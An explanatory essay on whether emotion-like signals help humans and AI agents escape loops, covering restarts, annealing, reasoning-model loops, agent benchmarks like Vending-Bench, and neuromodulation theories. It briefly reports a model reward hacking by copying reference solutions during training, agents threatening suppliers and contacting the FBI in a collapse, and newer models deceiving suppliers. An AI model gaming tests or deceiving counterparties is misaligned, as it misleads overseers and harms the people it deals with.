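Patel was impressed that emotions are so useful yet fairly simple to understand. Sutskever replied that there is a trade-off between complexity and robustness. Complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in a very broad range of situations. He suggested that our emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors, and that they still serve us well in a very different world because they are simple.

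A simple signal ignores most details, so changes in those details don't affect it. Fear of heights works on a cliff, a ladder or a skyscraper roof, whereas a detailed memory of which trees have weak branches is useless on the roof. But a simple signal depends heavily on the few facts it does use, so it can fail everywhere at once if those facts no longer indicate what they used to.

Sutskever's own counterexample is hunger, though he wasn't sure it counts as an emotion. He thinks it guides us badly now that food is abundant. Suppose hunger makes an animal eat 300 calories more than it uses whenever it finds food. If it finds food on five days a week and runs 750 calories short on each of the other two, it breaks even. If it finds food every day, the same simple signal no longer suits its environment, and it eats 2,100 calories a week more than it uses.

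Hunger is also a doubtful example of a value estimate. *Social drives 1* describes innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, as the brain's reward function. Rewards determine what counts as good, while a value function predicts how much reward will follow. Better predictions can't correct a wrong reward, so someone who predicts perfectly how much she will enjoy a third slice of cake may still eat too much.

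The same is true of machines. During training, GLM-5.2 sometimes passed coding tests by fetching reference solutions from the internet. A critic trained on those passes would rate finding a solution to copy as excellent progress. The developers detected and blocked the shortcut rather than improving the critic's value estimate.

Emotions may not be simple. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the innate signals that direct the brain's learning as "much more diverse, elaborate, and species specific" than the reward functions used to train AI. Fear may feel simple even if the brain needs complicated mechanisms to control when it occurs.

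The critics that Shan and colleagues tested provide a little evidence on this point. Their reasoning critic does far more computation than an ordinary one. Its error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's on familiar kinds of problems, and about 50 per cent lower on a harder mathematics exam and on science questions, which were less like its training problems. So a more complex way of producing an estimate can be more accurate in new situations. But both critics output only a single number, so the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for simple signals.

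Sutskever also said that the human value function is very robust, with a few exceptions around addiction. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview with Ilya Sutskever* replies that people are less robust than he thinks. Neither offers a measurement, and the answer probably depends on which situations one counts. For example, people can judge how well they are driving after a few hours of practice, but many will keep playing a slot machine while they lose money.

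### What an emotion adds to an estimate

Even a perfect value estimate wouldn't be an emotion, because an emotion also changes attention and readiness to act. Suppose a climber notices that her rope is fraying, and her estimate of her chance of getting down safely falls from 0.95 to 0.50. An approaching storm might lower it by the same amount, so she couldn't choose her response from the estimate alone. But fear of the rope breaking makes her look at the rope and tighten her grip on the rock, whereas fear of the storm makes her look for shelter.

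*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview with Ilya Sutskever* similarly objects that emotions carry more information than a single number and can often point to things a person has missed. Brain research may offer some support, since *Inner alignment in the brain* argues that reward is only one of the signals that deeper structures send to the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the learning and planning.

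An engineer could add the missing effects by building an emotion-like regulator. For instance, a sharp fall in an agent's value estimate could make it stop, reread its last few steps and put off any action that it can't undo. The critics in these training experiments only help to adjust the model during training, and the finished model works without them. If it gets stuck, like the one Sutskever described alternating between two bugs, it has to rely on what it learned in training to notice the problem. A model can learn to do this even when training scores only final answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that such training taught DeepSeek-R1 to correct itself partway through its reasoning.

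Like Elliot's case, Sutskever's story doesn't show whether the patient's trouble came from the loss of feeling, other damage, or both.

The commentator on the interview interprets this differently. He accepts that a person who relied on emotions for information or to resolve uncertainty would be in serious trouble without them, but denies that a mind needs emotions if it is aware enough of its situation in other ways. Similarly, a person who navigates by sight will be lost in the dark, but a bat will not. He adds that he has often used logic when his emotions failed to push him towards something new.

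Sutskever's "more slowly" referred to training, where a developer can run the extra attempts once and then use the finished model many times. The patient's slowness, however, affected every decision he made. A general problem solver that could learn without a value function but needed two hours to make a minor decision would be of little use in an emergency.

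## Getting out of loops and dead ends

Someone watching a man who has spent an hour choosing socks can't tell whether he will decide in the next minute or take hours more. Computer scientists call the general form of this difficulty the halting problem, which is to find a procedure that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

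The proof is by contradiction. If somebody had written a perfect detector, we could write a second program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses the detector to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When we run Contrary on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the detector predicted, so the detector is wrong about Contrary and can't be perfect.

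Replacing the detector with an emotion doesn't help. If a computer could in principle simulate the process that produces frustration, the proof applies to frustration as much as to a counter.

Some loops are still easy to recognise. Anyone can see that the walker at the fence will never arrive. A program that uses no randomness and gets no new input is certainly looping if its whole memory returns to an earlier state. But a program with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, so it could run for longer than the age of the universe before repeating one. A search that would succeed after a thousand years is as useless to most people as one that never ends. A problem solver therefore needs a rule for when to stop trying, but with any such rule it will sometimes abandon a search that was about to succeed or continue a hopeless one.

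### Restarting and cooling

The simplest rule is to give up after a fixed number of steps and begin again with different random choices. Suppose a search takes 10 steps half the time and 10,000 steps the other half. Left alone, it averages

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,005 steps.

If we restart the program after every 10 steps, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The program needs two attempts on average, or 20 steps, and the chance that it needs more than 100 steps is about one in a thousand. It doesn't need to detect whether it is in a long search.

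If the cutoff is too short, restarting can itself keep a program stuck. This search, for example, will never finish if we restart it after 9 steps. Restarting also doesn't help a program that makes the same choices every time, such as the walker.

Real searches can be more lopsided than this example. *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (Gomes, Selman and Kautz, 1998) studied programs that solve scheduling, planning and similar puzzles by making choices and backing out of those that fail. Most runs ended quickly, but a few took far longer because a bad early choice had committed the program to a huge region with no solution in it. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. For example, if the chance that a search lasts longer than *t* steps is 1/√*t*, the average length is infinite, because the rare long runs are so long. If we stop each attempt after 4 steps and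 start again, half of the attempts succeed and an attempt uses 3 steps on average, so the whole search averages 6 steps.

To choose the best cutoff, one has to know how long searches of that kind usually take, and a general problem solver facing a new problem doesn't know this. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, found a schedule that works without the information. It gives successive attempts these lengths:

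1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each time the program has completed two attempts of the same length, it makes one of twice that length. If the best possible cutoff would give an average of *L* steps, this schedule takes at most about a constant times *L* × log *L*, and no other schedule has a substantially better limit that holds for every search. For the search above, it averages about 137 steps, which is nearly seven times the ideal 20 but far fewer than 5,005. Programs that solve large logic problems now restart routinely.

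A restart throws away everything the program has built. Simulated annealing keeps the current solution and sometimes makes it worse on purpose. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), who introduced it in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, took the idea from the slow cooling of metals. The program proposes a random change and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability

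e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that costs 2 points has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at T = 4 and less than 2 per cent at T = 0.5. Minsky's climber in the dark would wander down off small peaks early in the night and become fussier towards morning. If the temperature falls slowly enough, the climber will almost certainly end up on the highest summit, but the cooling that guarantees this is too slow for most practical uses.

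### Frustration, boredom and ways to think

A clock and a cooling schedule don't depend on what is happening in the search. An emotion could improve on them by responding to progress, so that the solver persists when the search is going well and changes course when it isn't. Frustration would respond to repeated failure, and boredom to a situation where the solver has nothing left to learn.

In *Emotion-Based Control of Cooperating Heterogeneous Mobile Robots* (2002), Robin Murphy and colleagues gave real robots a form of frustration. One robot served snacks to guests at public events, and another brought it fresh supplies. If the second was delayed, the first could wait indefinitely with an empty tray. The robots' emotion-like states depended on how their tasks were going. A mild change of state adjusted how a robot carried out its current behaviour, while a stronger one made it switch to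 another. This broke the deadlocks without a central planner.

A timer could also have broken them, by making the waiter stop waiting after five minutes. The emotional states let the robot respond in stages, first adjusting and then switching. That is a sensible design, but we can't tell from the demonstration how much better it works than two timers, a short one for adjusting and a long one for switching.

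Roman Belavkin's *The Role of Emotion in Problem Solving* (2001) connects emotion with annealing. He worked with ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that chooses among rules by calculating a utility for each:

utility = P × G − C + noise,

where P is the estimated chance that the rule leads to the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost. With little noise, the model keeps choosing the rule that looks best, even if it has misjudged that rule. With more noise, it tries others. Belavkin proposed that success and failure should change the noise and the value of the goal in the way that emotion seems to change people's arousal and motivation. A solver that keeps failing then becomes less predictable, and one that has found a good method settles down. The result resembles annealing with a temperature that can rise again when things go wrong.

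In later work with Frank Ritter, Belavkin built a model that adjusted its own noise and matched experimental data fairly well. This match supports the model as a description of learning, but an engineer would still want to know whether it leaves dead ends sooner than a program on a fixed cooling schedule.

Boredom has a clearer advantage over a timer. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program for encountering things it predicts badly, so that familiar situations become "boring" and it moves on. But a program rewarded this way can get stuck watching television static, because it will never learn to predict static. Schmidhuber therefore changed the reward to the improvement in the program's predictions. If its error stays at 0.9 in front of the static and at 0.1 in an empty room, both are boring, while a maze where the error falls from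 0.8 to 0.5 is worth more time. A timer would allow the same time for all three. The advantage comes from measuring learning, however, and calling a lack of learning "boredom" adds nothing to the program.

Minsky gave emotion a larger role. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he argued that each emotional state is a different way to think, which turns some of the mind's many resources on and others off. Anger, for example, speeds up action and suppresses caution. He also described "critics", processes that detect a kind of trouble and select a way to think that suits it. When a problem is too hard, a critic might select a way of thinking that splits it into parts, replaces it with a simpler problem or leads to a request for help. This ends the current attempt and also changes the method, while a timer by itself can only end the attempt.

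Minsky had argued along similar lines in *16.1 Emotion*, a section of his earlier book *The Society of Mind*. A process called Work uses Anger to hold off Sleep. It can't switch Anger on directly, so it imagines a rival, Professor Challenger, to provoke it. Minsky thought this no less rational than using a stick to reach something. He also noticed that we call people machinelike both for caring about nothing, which leads to aimless wandering, and for being "implacably committed to some single cause", which leads to doing only one thing. He suspected that machines able to alter their own abilities would need complex checks and balances against both faults.

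But Minsky's critics could be ordinary software. A programmer can write a rule that splits up a problem after three failures, and by Minsky's own account emotions are types of thought, not a separate ingredient. His theory supports the need for several ways to think and something that switches between them. The difficult part is writing critics that recognise the trouble correctly, which the theory doesn't make easier.

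### How people get stuck

People often stay stuck in dead ends, so emotions don't reliably free them. Abraham Luchins (1942) asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice. After several problems that needed this method, he gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. Most of them used the same long method, though 23 − 3 is enough. People who hadn't practised the long method usually saw the short one. Psychologists call this effect mental set.

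Experts also get stuck on familiar solutions. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, showed strong chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. The players who found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution. These players had working emotions and wanted a better solution, but neither made them notice that they were repeating their search. They also had an answer that worked, so they had little reason to feel frustrated.

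Good moods may help people escape such habits. The usual test is Karl Duncker's candle problem, in which you get a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall so that it doesn't drip on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. In *Positive Affect Facilitates Creative Problem Solving* (1987), Isen, Daubman and Nowicki reported that about three-quarters of the people who had just watched a comedy film solved the problem, compared with a fifth of those who had watched a neutral film. Each group had only around a dozen people.

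Later research on mood is less encouraging. Greene and Noice (1988) found a similar benefit for the candle problem among schoolchildren, but Kaufmann and Vosburg (1997) found that people in a good mood did worse at insight problems, possibly because they were more easily satisfied with a first idea. Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2008) combined 25 years of studies of mood and creativity and found a correlation of only about 0.15 between positive mood and creative performance. Mood would then account for about 2 per cent of the differences in creative performance between people, so the jump from a fifth to three-quarters looks like a chance result or one peculiar to that experiment.

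Stress can make it harder to get out of a loop. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) had some volunteers hold a hand in ice water while somebody watched and filmed them. All the volunteers then learned which choices produced which foods and ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. The stressed volunteers kept making the choice that led to that food, while the others stopped. Habits are quick and need little thought, so relying on them makes sense when the danger is familiar, but in an unfamiliar emergency they can keep people repeating actions that no longer work.

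Emotion can also create a loop. Rumination is repetitive thinking about one's own distress and its causes. Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema (1995) had some gloomy students think about their feelings and themselves for eight minutes, and distracted other gloomy students with neutral subjects. Those who ruminated then came up with worse solutions to problems with friends and family, while the distracted students did about as well as students who weren't gloomy. Distraction resembles a restart, whereas in rumination a strong signal that something is wrong keeps bringing the person back to the same thoughts.

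### Reasoning models that go in circles

Language models get stuck in ways that can look similar. Sutskever described to Patel how a coding model fixes a bug but introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model brings back the first bug, and the two can keep alternating. He offered two explanations. The more whimsical one was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded and unaware of basic things. The other was that researchers choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want the models to do well on, so the models don't learn skills that carry over to ordinary work.

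A program can easily detect the loop by comparing each new version of the code with the old ones. If the code alternates between two versions, the third will match the first. But the model still has to find a fix that satisfies both requirements.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a cruder kind of loop on problems from a mathematics contest for high-school students. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37 per cent. Harder problems produced more loops. One small model looped in 30 per cent of its responses, although the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to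 copy looped in only 4 per cent.

The researchers traced part of the trouble to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30 per cent. The student learns to restate facts easily, but it can't tell the correct step from four others that are right in other proofs. It then spreads the 70 per cent over all five:

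chance of each = 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14.

Restating a fact is now the most probable action, at 0.30. A student that always takes the most probable action will restate facts forever. The model also assigns a passage a higher probability each time it repeats the passage, which makes the loop even harder to leave.

Randomness helps, as it does in annealing. A setting also called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than its first choice, and raising it removed most of the loops. But the student in the example would still take the correct step only 14 per cent of the time. If every wrong step brings it back to the same point, it needs about seven tries on average, while the teacher needs fewer than two. This fits what Pipis and colleagues observed at high temperatures, where the small models stopped looping but still gave much longer answers than the teacher.

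In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. One open model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62 per cent of the problems. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5 per cent when it reasoned before answering, and on none of the contest problems that the researchers used for comparison. In most models, size made no clear difference to the loop rate, unlike in the contest study.

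The study distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. Statement loops were far more common in reasoning models than in other models and typically began at an impasse. The model would express doubt, try again, doubt again and start more and more sentences with "But" or "Wait". Its internal states began to cycle while the wording was still changing, before the text repeated exactly. This resembles rumination only in its pattern, but it shows that adding more self-criticism to a stuck reasoner can make matters worse.

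Because the circling starts before the repetition, the researchers could build a warning system. It gives each sentence a score *x* for how much the model's internal state resembles a loop, and keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − *r*),

where *r* is the normal score. One suspicious sentence has little effect, but a long run of them pushes the total over a threshold. Functionally, this is close to mounting frustration. It caught between 64 and 76 per cent of loops in eight models, usually some 40 sentences in advance, and gave false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of normal responses.

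As with the car that braked for harmless objects, most alarms will be false if real trouble is rare. If 50 of 1,000 responses loop, a system that detects 74 per cent of loops and has the best false alarm rate, 24 per cent, would catch 37 of them and interrupt 228 sound responses. That may be acceptable if an interruption only makes the model check its work, but it is wasteful if the model has to start again.

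The system deals only with statements, because digits are harder. Repetition is evidence of a loop only if the task doesn't call for it. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, so a model that repeats 142857 for five hundred digits is giving the right answer.

### Agents that repeat their actions

Agents that use tools can repeat actions as well as words, which may cost money or send the same email twice. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for places where a model could keep calling itself or its tools without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, less than 1% of the total. The true number may be higher, because no scan can find every endless loop in every program.

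Even an agent with a limit can waste most of its steps. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted an agent as looping if it repeated a tool call and got the same result. On a set of tasks that require many tool calls, an agent based on Qwen3-8B looped in 29 per cent of tasks when it could see its whole history, and in 57 per cent when the software replaced old parts of the history with summaries to save space. Across six models, 59.5 per cent of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of other runs. Some of that gap may exist because hard tasks cause both loops and failures.

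Forgetting is one cause of loops. The researchers copied 300 histories and deleted the record of the agent's latest action from each copy. The agent repeated that action 3.3 per cent of the time with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. But the agent also looped with its full history, so forgetting isn't the only cause. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, found similar loops in a game where a model must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Strong models began sensibly by heading for broad topics with many links, but when a plan failed they often looped instead of making a new one, even though they could see a list of every page they had visited. Gemini 3.1 won 96 per cent of the easy games and 29 per cent of the hard ones.

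Several remedies are available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a guard that stores a short code for each tool call and breaks in if the same code appears twice within a set number of steps. A guard that looks back ten steps will catch an agent alternating between two actions but miss a cycle of twelve. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, calls for modules that let agents judge their own progress and interrupt futile loops, since agents are still bad at giving up or asking for help. Chen and colleagues compared some of these options on 300 tasks:

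| Version of the agent | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summarised history | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| … with a block on repeated calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| … with written reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| … trained on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| … trained on loops from other tasks too | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

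The block, the closest thing here to a plain rule, hardly changed what the agent tried to do. In a further test, the agent still proposed repeating an earlier call in 71 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the block. Written reflection had even less effect than the block.

The training worked much better. The researchers took the agent's own runs and paired each looping action with the first later action in the same run that broke the loop. They then trained the model to prefer the loop-breaking action in the situation where it had chosen the looping one. The method needs no reward, no correct answers and no signal resembling frustration. But it only works if the agent escaped at least sometimes, because a run that never leaves its loop provides no better action to learn from.

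However, removing the loops barely increased the share of tasks this agent solved, from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, though it took only a third of the steps. The same training raised the success rate of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. An agent that doesn't know how to solve a task will fail with or without loops, so breaking a loop helps more when the agent has other ideas to try.

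Noise has the same limitation. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave language models a puzzle with four sliding or rotating parts, some of which lock others. In a simulation with GPT-4o, an older model, they sometimes reported the opposite of what the model's action had done. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle in 23 per cent of trials. With 40 per cent of the reports false, it succeeded nearly three times as often and repeated fewer sequences of actions. But a simple strategy modelled on how people approach such puzzles solved the physical version every time using accurate information, so the noise was making up for a poor method of search.

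A better restart would keep what the failed attempt revealed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) periodically saves the agent's history and working environment together. A stuck agent can return to an earlier point, with its files restored, and keep information from its failed attempts. This improved success on long engineering tasks compared with the alternatives tested. The random restarts described above have no such memory, so they rely on luck. But rewinding works only for things a computer can restore, which excludes actions such as sending an email.

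### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simple business for months. Each agent started with $500, paid a simulated fee of $2 a day, and had to order products by email, stock a vending machine and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed.

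Most collapses began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It only had to check again later, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business was failing, wrote to executives who didn't exist, declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier threats with shorter and shorter deadlines, the last of which was one second. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses, because sales often stopped long after the memory had filled up, and the two times were only weakly correlated.

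These agents had noticed that something was wrong and interrupted their plans. Their messages were full of alarm, as are some more recent distressed messages from Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Whatever caused the alarm, it changed the agents' behaviour, but the new behaviour was useless because they had misunderstood the problem. A rule against repeating actions would have been no better, because repeating an inventory check that had found nothing was the right thing to do. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It gave up, wrote gloomy stories about itself for hundreds of messages, then looked again at the date of an old email and realised that the goods had arrived.

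Pressure seemed to matter too. When the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It tended to keep waiting for the next day, since waiting no longer cost anything.

Newer models rarely break down like this. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, replaced it with a version that lasts a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. When Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017, the company said the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. GPT-6 Astra has since reached $15,515 on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The company estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best agent makes.

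The balance at the end of the year is a poor guide to how often an agent gets stuck, because negotiation, pricing and honesty also affect it. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, a September 2026 post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, and that all three of the new models deceived their suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends this kind of test to several sites, says more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

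Real businesses are harder. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of 15 businesses, and every business lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89, largely because it spent little. The 77-hour trial was too short to show whether it was right to hold back or would have kept waiting indefinitely.

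A café in Stockholm reached a dead end that no alarm would detect. In his talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Petersson described asking the GPT model that ran the café to justify its opening hours. The model studied the sales records and replied that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. Nothing had failed, so there was nothing to be frustrated about, and the records would support the same conclusion every month. The model could escape only by trying something it had no reason to think was better, such as staying open late on a few randomly chosen evenings.

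## Body-like needs and signals that adjust the whole system

The café agent's trouble was more with how rarely it experimented than with any one decision. Most learning programs have settings for how often they experiment, how fast they learn and how far ahead they look. Engineers usually choose the values by rule of thumb or by trying many combinations. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, point out that this will be especially restrictive for a system that has to keep learning new tasks.

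Animals seem to adjust similar settings as they go. Small groups of cells, a few tens of thousands in a human, release chemicals called neuromodulators over wide areas of the brain, so one signal can change how the whole system learns or acts. Some researchers see this global modulation as the core of emotion and have tried to copy it in machines.

### Four chemicals and four settings

In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya matched the four main neuromodulators to four quantities in reinforcement learning:

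| Chemical | Quantity | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Temporal-difference error, δ | Shows whether things are going better or worse than predicted |
| Serotonin | Discount, γ | A high value favours large rewards later over small ones now |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | A high value makes the program choose the best-looking option nearly every time |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | A high value makes new results quickly outweigh old ones |

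Small changes in these settings can change a program's behavior a good deal. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 35 now, so a program will pass up an immediate reward of 20 to get it. With γ = 0.8, the same reward is worth about 11 now, so the program takes the 20.

Under the usual rule, the program chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). If two options have values of 2 and 1, it picks the better one more than 99 per cent of the time at β = 5, but only 62 per cent of the time at β = 0.5. OIST's course text *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning* explains that a learning rate of α roughly averages over the last 1/α results. A rate of 0.01 therefore gives steady estimates in a stable world but needs about a hundred results to catch up after a change.

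Changing a learning rate may be related to emotion, though it isn't an emotion itself. In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) cites clinical evidence that human emotions accompany activity in these chemical systems. He describes an exploring animal as curious, easily distracted and quick to learn about its surroundings. A low β and a high α would produce roughly the same behavior in a program.

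### Bad luck or a changed world

A system that adjusts its own settings has to know when to do so. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses. Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows that it is sometimes wrong. This is expected uncertainty, and one wrong forecast is no reason to stop trusting the source. If the forecast suddenly becomes much less reliable, perhaps because of El Niño, the person faces unexpected uncertainty and should look for other sources.

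Yu and Dayan propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. In their model, a person relies on one cue at a time. If *e* is the estimated chance that the cue will be wrong, the person should conclude that the situation has changed when

doubt about the cue > *e* ÷ (0.5 + *e*).

The threshold is about 0.02 for a cue that fails 1 per cent of the time, so a single failure may be enough to cross it. For a cue that fails 30 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.375, and a single failure probably means nothing. A fixed limit on retries allows the same number of failures in both cases.

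The exact calculation would require tracking every possible cue, which Yu and Dayan think is too demanding for a brain. Their model instead tracks one cue and two levels of doubt. In simulations it usually detected when the useful cue had changed, though it gave some false alarms, mostly when the cue was unreliable. This supports the view that a crude global signal helps a mind with limited resources, although a programmer can write the same rule in a line of code.

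More doubt isn't always better. In one experiment, rats navigated a maze in which the useful cues changed from locations to visual signs. Rats given a drug that raised their noradrenaline learned the new cues faster. Yu and Dayan warn that these rats are not faster learners in general, because they are also more likely to think a task has changed when it hasn't. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* (2005), Dayan and Yu extended the theory to brief bursts of noradrenaline, which they compared to interrupts like those Simon described.

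### How well the theories have held up

Doya's mapping has proved too simple, even for dopamine, its best-supported part. Avery and Krichmar (2017) note in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* that dopamine cells also respond to new or striking events unrelated to reward. Losing dopamine mainly impairs how animals perform a task and leaves their learning intact, which is unexpected if dopamine is the learning signal.

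The evidence on serotonin is mixed. Certain serotonin cells fire more while rats wait for food or water, and activating them makes animals more willing to wait, as Doya predicted. People with temporarily lowered serotonin more often choose a small reward now over a larger one later. But serotonin also affects how animals switch between choices and how fast they learn, and *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* describes the results of direct tests as complex. Lee and colleagues concluded that researchers disagree too much about what serotonin signals for anyone to build it into a program.

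Researchers also disagree about which neuromodulator sets the learning rate. Doya proposed acetylcholine, but Avery and Krichmar cite later models that assign the role to serotonin or noradrenaline. Noradrenaline's effect on exploration depends on its timing. Short bursts over a low baseline are associated with concentration on a task, while a steady high level is associated with distraction and exploration.

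Yu and Dayan's distinction has more experimental support. In *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, 128 volunteers took drugs that block particular brain chemicals and responded to sequences that changed without warning. The results suggested that noradrenaline affects learning about unexpected changes, and that acetylcholine affects whether people attribute a surprise to chance or to a new situation. *How uncertain are you?*, which used pupil size as a sign of noradrenaline activity, also supports the distinction. But it found that the two kinds of uncertainty aren't independent, because people who expect a lot of noise have trouble noticing real changes.

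An engineer can use these ideas even if the biology is wrong. Lee and colleagues built a learner that runs several copies of itself and measures two things for each option: how much its payoffs vary (A), and how much the copies disagree about its average payoff (E). Disagreement suggests that the learner doesn't yet know the situation well. It then sets

α = E ÷ (E + A) and β = 1 ÷ (average E over all options).

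Suppose A is 4 for every option. When E is also 4, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the program learns quickly and chooses almost at random. Once the copies agree better and E falls to 0.25, α drops to about 0.06 and β rises to 4.

Lee and colleagues tested their learner on a gambling task in which all the payoffs changed at unpredictable times. One of the methods they compared it with was Discounted-UCB, a standard method that gives old results less weight over time and favours options whose payoffs are uncertain. They found an advantage for their learner, though the results varied widely. This comparison is fairer than most comparisons with simulated agents because Discounted-UCB also adapts. But the new learner's version of noradrenaline is a statistical variance, and running several copies takes extra computation.

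A separate signal may not be necessary. The OIST chapter describes a 2018 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a network on many gambling tasks with different odds. Afterwards, the network could adapt to new odds without changing its connections, because its internal activity kept track of recent results. Language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from the text in their prompt.

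### Rewards from needs

These settings control how a system learns, but they don't determine what counts as a reward. In most reinforcement learning, the programmer decides that. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of a body. Each internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, and drive measures how far the variables are from their set points:

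drive = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where each *d* is one variable's distance from its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how strongly large distances count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of energy and 2 degrees too warm has a drive of √(3⁴ + 2⁴) = √97, or 9.85. Eating one unit of food leaves it 2 units short and lowers the drive to √32, or 5.66, so the reward is 4.19. The second unit brings a reward of 1.53 and the third only 0.12. A fourth would take the animal past its set point and bring a reward of −0.12. Needs also compete, so the first unit of food would have brought a reward of 5.00 if the animal had been at the right temperature.

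A learner with this reward can learn to stop eating when it has had enough, unlike one that gets the same reward for every mouthful. Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising these rewards amounts to keeping the body as close as possible to its set points, provided that the learner discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards and penalties along the way cancel out, so the total depends only on the drive at the start and end. For example, a learner whose drive rises from 5 to 50 before falling to 0 earns a total of 5, the same as if it had gone straight to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the detour earns −45 + 0.9 × 50 = 0, while the direct route earns 5.

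The theory also covers acting before a need arises, which the mapping robot couldn't do because it fetched water only when its need crossed a threshold. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared as the animals learned to warm up in advance. When the cue came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because preventing a deviation brought more reward than correcting it later.

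Such rewards can still mislead. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much food will help, before digestion shows the real effect. Very tasty food may make this estimate too high and lead to overeating. A machine that estimated its own needs from a sensor would have the same weakness.

### Networks with something to lose

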